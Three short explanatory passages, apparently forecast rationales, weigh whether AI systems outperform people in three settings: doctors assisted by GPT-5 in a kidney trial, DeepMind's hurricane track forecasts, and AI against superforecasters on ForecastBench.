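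Doctors using GPT-5 in the kidney trial scored almost 20 points below GPT-5 alone, so they would have to improve by that much just to match it. A gain is also harder to detect when the model is better. If the AI alone is right 90% of the time and doctors raise that to 95%, a trial needs roughly 430 answers in each group for an 80% chance of a significant result. The lung-disease study, however, found synergy with a specialised program, and a trial that trains its doctors well might find it with a general model too.

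DeepMind's model had two-day hurricane track errors about 16% smaller than the official forecast's in 2025, and preliminary figures for 2026 show it further ahead. Comparing the official forecast with whichever model turns out best that season also favors the models. The forecasters could catch up by following the AI models more closely, but they also want to keep the official track steady from one forecast to the next. A season with few storms could produce almost any result.

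The best AI systems had roughly matched superforecasters on ForecastBench by July 2026, and they have had more time to improve since. Comparing one human group with the best of many AI systems also favors the AI systems, because only one of them has to win. The probability is limited by the possibility that superforecasters will score better on new questions than their adjusted 2024 score, which the AI systems have been measured against.
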